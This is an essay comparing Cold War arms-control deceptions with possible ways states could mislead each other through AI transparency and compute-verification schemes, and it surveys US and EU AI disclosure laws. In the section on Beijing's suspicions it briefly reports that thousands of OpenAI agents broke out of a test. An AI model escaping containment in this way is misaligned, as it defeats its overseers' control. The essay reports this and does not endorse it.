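In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, died of anthrax. The official death toll was 64. A military laboratory stood just upwind of the area where most of the victims fell ill. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals.

Washington asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. Moscow repeated the story about the meat. It also accused the Americans of trying to speed up the arms race and undermine the convention, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. American analysts did not believe the explanation, but the convention gave them no right to visit the city, so they could only keep asking.

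The Soviet Union gave out more information about the Sverdlovsk outbreak later in the 1980s, and this misled people more effectively than its earlier silence. At a treaty conference in Geneva in 1986, its experts presented the claim that contaminated meat was the cause. Three doctors who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak toured the United States in 1988 and gave more medical detail. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a leading authority on the subject, thought their account was plausible, though Moscow repeatedly refused his requests to visit the city.

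The cover story collapsed after the Soviet Union dissolved. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and the samples showed that victims had inhaled the anthrax. Meselson and colleagues finally reached the city, traced where the victims had been, and reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that infected meat would not have produced.

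### What the yearly declarations left out

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on their first confidence-building measures. From 1987 they were to exchange information each year about laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs and about unusual outbreaks of disease. They also promised to encourage scientists to publish their results and meet foreign colleagues.

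The Soviet Union's declarations included the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk but, according to Leitenberg's slides, described all Soviet work as defensive throughout Gorbachev's time in office. The Americans compared the declarations with their own intelligence. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush sent Congress a report that welcomed the Soviet data but noted that some suspected weapons sites were missing. Meselson quotes the report in a newsletter from UNIDIR (1991), the UN's disarmament research institute.

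So the declarations gave the United States a little information. A rival with a reasonably good list of its own can compare it with a false one, and the omissions suggest what the other side wants to hide. The entry for Sverdlovsk also gave American diplomats something specific to ask about, and in a cable the State Department (1989) requested clarification of what the laboratory did. But most members of the convention had no satellites or spies to check the forms, so a false declaration would have looked to them much like an honest one.

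Soviet government documents published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show how earlier lies made it harder to be open later. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day, calling its wording unfortunate.

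The prospect of inspections had more effect than the forms did. In November 1986 the Politburo, the party's top committee, began discussing the germ programme because a treaty on chemical weapons was under negotiation and would probably bring foreign inspectors. It planned to destroy the stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs, but to keep the research and the factories. The military then delayed even this limited destruction for several years. The expectation of inspections therefore helped get rid of some weapons, but it also gave Soviet officials a reason to hide the rest of the programme better.

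### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described the organisation's size and its work on genetically altered germs. His account gave Western governments, which had suspected an offensive programme for years, a witness who had managed part of it.

London and Washington kept the matter quiet because they wanted Gorbachev's help over Germany and arms control, and did not want to weaken him at home. In May 1990 their ambassadors protested privately. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a memo on the programme that admitted some facts and distorted others. To tell the Americans the whole truth, Gorbachev would have needed more accurate information from his officials.

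Leitenberg counts up to fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to close the Soviet biological weapons programme. Both men denied that it existed, and Gorbachev did not disclose even what he knew about it. The answer that officials in Zaikov's office wrote for Shevardnadze's meeting with the US secretary of state in August 1990 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

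Biopreparat itself helped to write the formal reply to the protest. Its deputy director, Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), took the draft to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to the University of Maryland slides, Karpov told him, "none of what is written here is true". So a diplomat may pass on a declaration that he knows is false or cannot check.

Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and, by his own account in *Biohazard*, gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. Defectors can also be wrong or embellish their accounts over time. Alibek later wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared germ warheads for its SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence for such a weapon and notes that Alibek had not mentioned it when American officials first questioned him.

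### The visits of 1991 and after

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts kept to the cover story that the research was defensive, but at Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors saw large chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At Vector, a scientist told one of them about experiments with smallpox, which by international agreement only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to keep. Managers quickly denied this. The experts went home more suspicious.

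These visits revealed more than any earlier transparency measure, even though the hosts had months to prepare. Pasechnik had already told the visitors what to look for, and they could question staff who had not all learned the same story. Without a defector's help, a team might have been reassured by the sight of four well-equipped research institutes.

The Soviet Union insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet team that toured American sites, including Fort Detrick. He wrote later that he saw no sign of a weapons programme and that this helped him decide to leave. His impression was accurate, but the team's superiors ignored it and got the report they wanted, which accused the Americans.

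Yeltsin took over as leader of an independent Russia that same month, and under American pressure he admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had continued until March of that year. Members of the convention had recently added a form for describing past weapons programmes. The American and British governments found Russia's first answer inadequate, and in September, after more defections, they got Russia to promise a fuller one. In the same agreement, the Trilateral Statement, Russia promised to let them visit its military laboratories as well as the civilian ones.

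Western teams visited more civilian sites, and what they saw supported their suspicions, but they never got into the military sites. Russian negotiators first asked for agreed definitions and detailed rules for the visits, then for access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. Leitenberg thinks the Russians used these requests to exhaust the talks, which ended in 1996, though both requests sound reasonable because a state that opens its laboratories will want limits and equal treatment. The officials who had run the weapons programme kept their jobs and advised on the negotiations.

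Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In 2014 the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

Meselson had instead proposed in the UNIDIR newsletter that states invite foreign scientists to work inside their defence laboratories. He argued that nobody can make banned weapons openly, so this might give more assurance than detailed forms. The arrangement would have made it much harder to misuse a declared laboratory, but it would not have revealed the sites that Moscow left off its list.

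### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop either superpower from defending its whole territory against missiles. Such a defence would need very large radars to guide the interceptors, and these take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards, where they could warn of an attack but would be less useful for defending against one.

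In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Soviet officials could not deny that the radar existed, so they lied about its purpose. They said it would track spacecraft, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere.

Soviet officials knew privately that the radar contradicted the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Central Committee staff, wrote in a December 1986 note, since published by the National Security Archive, that it did so because it faced inwards across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union answered American complaints by complaining about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Some Western specialists also thought that these radars might break the treaty, so the Soviet complaints were not simply invented.

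The American government was right about the violation, but many in Washington misread the radar's purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described it as a possible "battle manager" for a nationwide defence. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) presented it as a sign that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that it was an early-warning radar, built to close a gap in coverage to the north-east. The Soviets had put it at a prohibited site because building near existing transport links was cheaper. The CIA did not declassify this assessment until 2000, so the public argument went on without it.

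In September 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site. They found an unfinished, poorly built structure with none of the protection a radar would need to keep working in a nuclear war. The visit cast doubt on both the official Soviet account and the most alarming American one. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, suggested that Moscow might be using the tour to admit a mistake without saying so.

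The Soviet Union took two more years to admit the violation. In 1988 it offered to take the radar down if Washington promised to keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, and then handed the site to its Academy of Sciences. An ambassador in Moscow told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the pyramids, had been an open violation all along. He presented the confession as proof that the government no longer concealed its mistakes, but ten months later he read out the false statement about biological weapons.

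The two cases differed mainly in what outsiders could see. Denying the purpose of a ten-storey radar did Moscow more harm each year. In April 1987 *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a commercial satellite picture of the radar, so anyone could see it, but the germ laboratories looked ordinary from above.

### What the "strategic deception" writers got right

In the 1980s a group of American writers and officials argued that incidents like these belonged to a single Soviet plan, which they called strategic deception. They said Moscow used arms control, double agents and camouflage together to make the United States misjudge Soviet strength. The magazine article *Disinformation*, subtitled *Why the CIA Cannot Verify an Arms-Control Agreement*, emphasised the case of "Fedora", a KGB officer at the United Nations who had offered to spy for the FBI. It argued that he was still working for Moscow.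 The idea reached the White House, where National Security Council staff kept an article on Soviet strategic deception in their files.

These writers were right that Moscow was cheating on the biological weapons treaty and lying about it at the highest level, and they were right about the radar. They were much less accurate on several other claims.

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons, which witnesses called "yellow rain", for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Laboratories in several countries could not confirm the first reports of poison, and the yellow spots they examined were pollen-filled bee droppings. Leitenberg also concluded that the Soviet programme had not produced these toxins. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* included this charge alongside the correct one about the secret germ programme,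 which gave anyone who had looked closely at yellow rain a reason to doubt the rest of the booklet.

**Missile accuracy.** Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet records to show that American estimates had substantially overstated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. That finding contradicts a claim in this literature that double agents and doctored test signals had tricked the CIA into thinking the missiles were less accurate than they were. By the late 1970s many Americans feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos. Podvig found that the Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and that Moscow had probably never tried to build one that could.

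Errors of this kind matter because small differences in accuracy have large effects. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of their target, then:

*chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ c)²)*

Suppose *R* is 300 metres. If *c* is 200 metres, each warhead has a 79 per cent chance of success, and an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos would leave about 44 intact. If *c* is 400 metres, the chance falls to 32 per cent and about 458 would survive, more than enough to retaliate. (The numbers are invented and treat each warhead as independent.)

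*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials*, published by the National Security Archive, suggests that Moscow had a similar fear. Nearly all of those interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their evidence came from accurate, undoctored satellite photographs, which showed American silos standing close together with little protection. Soviet planners took this to mean that the Americans did not expect to be attacked before they fired.

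Some Soviet deception about military strength made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Zilinskas thinks it helped persuade officials in the Carter administration that Moscow was far ahead in chemical weapons and would probably use them in a war, although Soviet planners gave them a minor role. Anyone who assumes that all deception is meant to hide strength will misread cases like this. That assumption is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat missing evidence as a sign of how well the other side hides things.

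### False nerve gas research

The United States ran its own deception for much of the same period. In 1959 the FBI arranged for Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, to meet a Soviet naval attaché, who recruited him as a spy. Cassidy then spent two decades passing on documents that the FBI and the army had chosen. The operation, code-named Shocker, lasted 23 years and exposed ten Soviet spies, according to Penguin Random House's summary of *Cassidy's Run* (2000), a history by the journalist David Wise.

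Some of the documents described a nerve gas that American chemists had tried and failed to make stable enough to use. The operation's planners hoped Soviet chemists would waste years on it, but those chemists might have succeeded or found something better along the way. The historian Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, thought the operation might have spurred Moscow to develop deadlier weapons.

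The evidence for this is thin. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which reviewed American progress in chemical and biological weapons and ordered similar Soviet preparations, but he could not get the decree itself. The United States also had large programmes of both kinds in 1967, so Soviet leaders had good reason to be alarmed even without false documents.

The biological part of the deception was more reckless. After Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. This contradicted the president's policy while American diplomats were negotiating a ban. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year. According to the University of Maryland slides, the White House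 committee for covert operations did not oversee everything the FBI did.

The false reports came shortly before the Soviet leadership approved an expansion of its own germ warfare programme, and historians disagree about whether they had any effect. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that the reports may have led Moscow to enlarge its anthrax programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that he did not think they had affected the decision to violate the treaty. None of the former officials he interviewed had heard of the reports, and the Central Committee papers he had seen did not mention them.

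But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. Zilinskas argues that Soviet military intelligence helped win over doubters in the General Staff with reports of a hidden American programme. Some of those reports could have come from the double agents, although nobody has proved it. Even if the deception changed nothing, it gave Soviet officials evidence to cite if they wanted to distrust Nixon's announcement and, later, the tour of Fort Detrick.

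### The missile-defence test

In 1983 and 1984 the US Army tested an interceptor designed to destroy a warhead in space by crashing into it. For the first two of the four tests, it also planned to fool Soviet sensors. If the interceptor passed close to the target but missed, an explosive charge would blow up the target to make the test look like a hit. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the deception was meant to influence arms control talks.

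Both interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work, and the army dropped the plan. The third test also failed. In the fourth, in June 1984, the interceptor hit its target, and supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative cited the hit as evidence that missile defence could work.

In 1993 former officials told *The New York Times* that the army had rigged the successful test too, and that Congress had been among those fooled. GAO's investigators found no evidence for this. They did find that the army had made the target easier to detect by heating it before launch and turning it side-on to the interceptor. Such help is common in early experiments, but it makes a hit less impressive.

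The plan therefore probably never deceived Moscow about a test result, but it made a real success look suspicious ten years later. The deception was also hard to confine to Moscow, because if the charge had gone off, the army would have had to tell Congress that the test had failed and hope that Soviet intelligence did not hear about it.

### How the deceptions came out

| Deception | What exposed it | How long it took |
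|---|---|---|
| **Soviet germ weapons after the 1972 treaty** | A defector, and later Yeltsin's admission | 17 years to the defection, 20 to the admission |
| **The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak** | Émigrés' reports, then hidden medical samples and fieldwork | Months for suspicion, 13 years for an admission |
| **The purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar** | Satellite photographs | Several years after building began, and six more for an admission |
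| **False American nerve gas research** | A journalist's book | About 40 years |
| **The missile-defence plan** | Former officials talking to a newspaper | 10 years |

Treaty declarations exposed none of these deceptions. Insiders exposed most of them, and outsiders discovered only the radar through their own observation. Declarations and visits became useful once somebody had other information to compare them with.

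These cases are not a fair sample of Cold War deceptions, because historians can study only the ones that came to light. If every secret had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, about 40 per cent would still be hidden after 18 years. That rate is invented, and the real one must vary a great deal between countries.

Much of what historians know about Soviet decisions comes from the thousands of pages of notes and official papers that Katayev kept, which are now at Stanford University. If he had not kept them, or if the Soviet government had not collapsed, historians might still attribute Gorbachev's denials to ignorance. The Russian military's own records on biological weapons remain closed. Journalists, congressional auditors and retired officials who wanted to talk could expose American deceptions, so the United States may appear in the record more often than a more secretive state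 that deceived its rivals just as much.

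## How could a state mislead others through AI transparency measures?

A state that wanted to break an AI agreement could still sign it, file declarations and let in visitors, as the Soviet Union did while breaking the ban on germ weapons. Even if every fact it disclosed were true, its rival could believe that the state had fewer chips, weaker models or safer laboratories than it did.

### Four kinds of false reassurance

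Suppose state A asks to test state B's most capable model. B could hand over a weaker one instead. *Summary*, a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests checking that the model under test has the same weights as the one B trained or deployed. This check would expose a substitution, but not a better model that B had never shown to anyone.

To look for undeclared models, A could compare the computing power B's declared models required with what B's chips can supply. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If B's best declared model took 10^26 to train, B should be able to explain how it used the other 92 per cent. Serving customers might account for most of it, and A could check that explanation against the number of users B's companies report.

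B could also declare **some facilities and not others**. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if B tried to hide it. At the speed above, 10,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

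Sales records could show that a state's list is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues would also look at the suppliers of other specialised parts, and compare each declared building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms.

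**Selective reporting** is harder to call deception, because every developer chooses what to publish. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year. The other five may have had bad results, run no tests, or not bothered to publish their results. Outsiders can still test released models, and the victims of an accident can report it. States could also agree on a list of tests in advance, so that a missing result would be obvious.

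Finally, B could **flood a channel** with true but useless material. Suppose B reports 2,000 minor faults a month through an incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up, and A's analysts can study only 50 of them properly. If they pick at random, they have a 2.5 per cent chance of studying a serious incident buried among the rest. Because the reports are true, no evidence can contradict them. But A might learn of the incident from a leak or a customer, and then find that B had mentioned it in one line among the minor faults.

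### When a false declaration backfires

A state that makes a false declaration risks being caught in a lie, which it would avoid by declaring nothing. Suppose B signs a list of twelve large data centres and A's satellites find a thirteenth. A can then show other governments that B lied, whereas if B had declared nothing, the images would show only that the data centre exists. A defector from B would also have a specific claim to contradict.

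B then has to repeat the lie in every later declaration or explain why the number changed. The Soviet defence minister recognised this problem in 1990, when he objected to sharing information about germ weapons. Better software may also expose the lie in old records years later.

How much a state loses by deceiving others depends on when they find out. The Soviet germ weapons programme ran for 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed before a senior insider defected. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive lead within two years may not care if its deception is discovered in twenty. It may also hope that a rival who discovers the deception will keep quiet, as Britain and the United States did in 1989 because they wanted Gorbachev's help on other issues.

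### When does cheating stop paying?

Cryptographers have studied parties that will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call them covert adversaries, and think the term fits many companies and governments that can't risk the embarrassment of exposure. Their protocols guarantee at least a fixed chance of catching any cheating, which they call the deterrence factor.

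In one protocol, a party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other side opens one at random to check it. If the first party rigs one copy, it has a 50% chance of getting caught. With ten copies, of which the other side opens nine, the chance rises to 90%.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism from engineers and policy experts, applies this idea to AI agreements. Cheating doesn't pay if:

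*chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating*

Suppose state B would gain 10 from cheating and lose 50 if exposed. To deter B, state A needs a detection chance of just over 20 per cent, which is far easier to achieve than perfect monitoring. If B would lose only 12, A needs more than 83 per cent. If B would lose less than 10, even certain detection won't deter it.

### Checking 3,000 records

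Random sampling can make detection likely without much work. Suppose B's declared data centres keep a record of every workload, meaning each job the chips perform, and monitoring hardware stops B from altering the records later. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and A checks *n* of them at random, then:

*chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 0.1 per cent of the records break the rules, the chance that 3,000 checks find no violations is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. A therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

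| Records checked | If 1% break the rules | If 0.1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 63% | 10% |
| **300** | 95% | 26% |
| **1,000** | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| **3,000** | Almost 100% | 95% |

Checking 3,000 records works about as well on a billion records as on a million, but it is likely to miss violations that make up too small a share of the total. In the working draft's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 17 million requests. If B needed only 1,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would find one about once every 15 years.

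B could reduce A's chance of finding a violation further by flooding the log with harmless records. If B adds nine for every existing record, the share of violations falls to 0.01 per cent and A's chance of finding one falls to 26 per cent. A could respond by sampling jobs in proportion to the chip time they used, so that B would have to use real computing power on the added records.

The formula also covers only recorded workloads. If B does its forbidden training at an undeclared site, A could check every record from the declared sites and find nothing wrong. A reader of the draft raised this objection and was told that finding hidden data centres was a separate problem that the system did not solve. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that without a way to find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

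### False alarms and deniable faults

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the checks make no mistakes. Suppose they wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent records. In a sample of 3,000, A would get about 30 false alarms along with the three real violations it could expect to draw. Even if B were honest, the number of false alarms would usually fall between 20 and 40, so three more flags would not stand out, and A would have to investigate all 33 or so.

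A mismatch in the records may mean cheating, but it can also occur because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory or software misjudged an unusual job. B could take advantage of this by blaming any mismatch on a malfunction. Commenters on the working draft feared that a patient cheat could hide violations among the errors until the inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously, particularly if AI systems had to judge what each workload was for.

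But if A treats every mismatch as a violation, it will accuse an honest state and the agreement will collapse. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse only parties that cheated. An AI inspector probably can't meet that standard, though a mathematical protocol can.

A could also make its equipment fail on purpose, using the failure to carry one bit of stolen information out of the building. The working draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree on a normal rate of equipment faults and investigate anything above it. They would also need to test the system beforehand to learn its usual errors, and agree on the steps between an alarm and an accusation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an arrangement in which the two sides also agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

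### Would China sign an agreement in order to break it?

Some American analysts think that no such arrangement would restrain China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing "intends to cheat". They expect the law to make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies don't. They argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind.

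As evidence, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty targets.

Little of this concerns China breaking an arms agreement. Chip smugglers evade American export controls, which Beijing never promised to follow, and states spy on each other whether or not they have signed an agreement. The trade record is more relevant, but Dodge and Hochberg say China used its power to stop its partners from enforcing the rules. They also say the other powers knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. In both cases the problem was weak penalties for violations rather than difficulty detecting them. That is at least as much a reason to set penalties in advance and be willing to impose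 them as it is a reason to have no agreement.

The Soviet cases support Dodge and Hochberg better. Moscow broke a germ weapons treaty that had no inspections, and built a forbidden radar where satellites were bound to see it. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they say American institutions ruled out any cheating, since those institutions did not stop the US Army from planning to fake a missile-defence test to influence arms control talks.

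In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, recalls that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He concludes that China would resist any serious limits and would be unlikely to keep to them if it did agree. This partly contradicts Dodge and Hochberg, who think China strongly favours AI arms control. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) gives a less one-sided account of the talks, in which the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation.

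McGuire thinks China might comply with an agreement if it were much further behind and feared detection and reprisal. He would therefore tighten export controls first and seek an agreement later. But Washington can't threaten to cut off chips it has already cut off, so this policy would remove one of the main penalties for cheating. McGuire responds that a lead of 18 to 24 months, instead of today's eight months, would give Beijing more to fear from American AI itself.

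Other writers reply that an agreement doesn't need good faith. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two sides only have to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough to deter it. Scher and colleagues likewise put verification at the centre of their proposed treaty because the parties don't trust each other.

Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They are right about models, but they make the same claim about computing power, which outsiders can often trace when a training run is large.

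### What Beijing suspects

Chinese commentators also doubt American good faith. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise, according to Thorbecke. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, the state-backed *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

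Amodei had given them some grounds for this, because he also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China. By one estimate, China has access to only a seventh as much computing power as the United States, so a freeze at present levels would preserve a large American advantage.

Some of the suspicion would be hard for any American policy to overcome. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Dodge and Hochberg are similarly suspicious of Chinese proposals, and call international AI governance an "attack vector".

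Beijing also worries that American laboratories would advance in secret while China restrained its own developers. Wagman points out that if China believed this was happening, it would have good reason to break the deal. The fear is reasonable, because American companies do keep unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell. But China has its own reasons to want restraint. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that one of China's internet regulators warned of an "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had broken out of a test.

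Some American analysts would avoid the problem by promising very little. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks without a signed agreement, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes only a modest exchange of technical practices. The November pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI isn't much firmer, since neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If either side broke that pledge, the other would struggle to prove it.

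## Do domestic AI transparency laws conflict with national security secrecy?

When a law makes AI companies publish safety information for citizens, foreign intelligence services can read it too, so a government can reveal a good deal to its rivals without signing any agreement with them. But whatever a company or government hides from foreign spies is usually also hidden from voters, customers and independent scientists.

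AI transparency laws have so far mostly avoided conflict with national security secrecy. California, New York and the European Union ask companies to publish summaries and send more sensitive material to officials. None requires companies to publish their model weights or training methods. The harder disputes are about who decides that something is secret, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

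### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, respond to them, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One example is a model helping someone make a biological weapon. With each new model, developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part.

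A foreign analyst could learn from these reports roughly what a model can do and how worried its developer is. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose the compute, dates or methods of a training run, so the analyst could not work out how many chips the developer had used.

State officials receive more information than the public does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymized information about incidents each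 year, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which one was responsible for an unusual incident.

Under SB 53, only officials receive information about what developers have built but not yet released. This protects secrets well but does little to reassure a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors hold back more readily when they can see each other's unreleased work.

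Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to send that version to the state, so no official routinely checks whether a redaction was justified.

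SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes a published risk summary only slightly more credible than it would be with no penalty for lying, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If hiding a bad test result is worth more than $1 million to a company, the fine alone won't deter it, even if detection is certain.

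SB 53 gives the federal government broad exemptions. It doesn't count the government's lawful activities as catastrophic risks, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon ordered a model under a contract that forbade the developer to mention it, the contract would probably override the duty to publish a report.

### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She complained that the original lacked "adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

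The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Companies must publish similar documents and may redact them on similar grounds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment left the main transparency duties largely intact but redefined large developers by revenue. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

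The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This makes it harder to predict how much information companies will eventually have to hand over, and the office will need to protect whatever it collects.

The federal government could still override both states' laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cited the problem of having "50 discordant" sets of rules and was not based on the risk that foreign spies might read what companies publish.

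An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress had passed no replacement when New York finished its law in March 2026, and the White House's agreement with AI companies that September left legislation for later. California's SB 53 already allows for federal action. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least about as strict.

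### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators collect much more sensitive information than under either state law, but publish little of it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but not those for general-purpose models.

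The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 alarmed investors and officials around the world, but it took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and would have fallen below both thresholds.

Developers must publish a summary of the material a model learned from and have a policy on copyright, but they must disclose far more to officials. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training ends. It must keep technical documents stating the compute, training time and energy use, and hand them over on request. The Commission can also demand access to the model.

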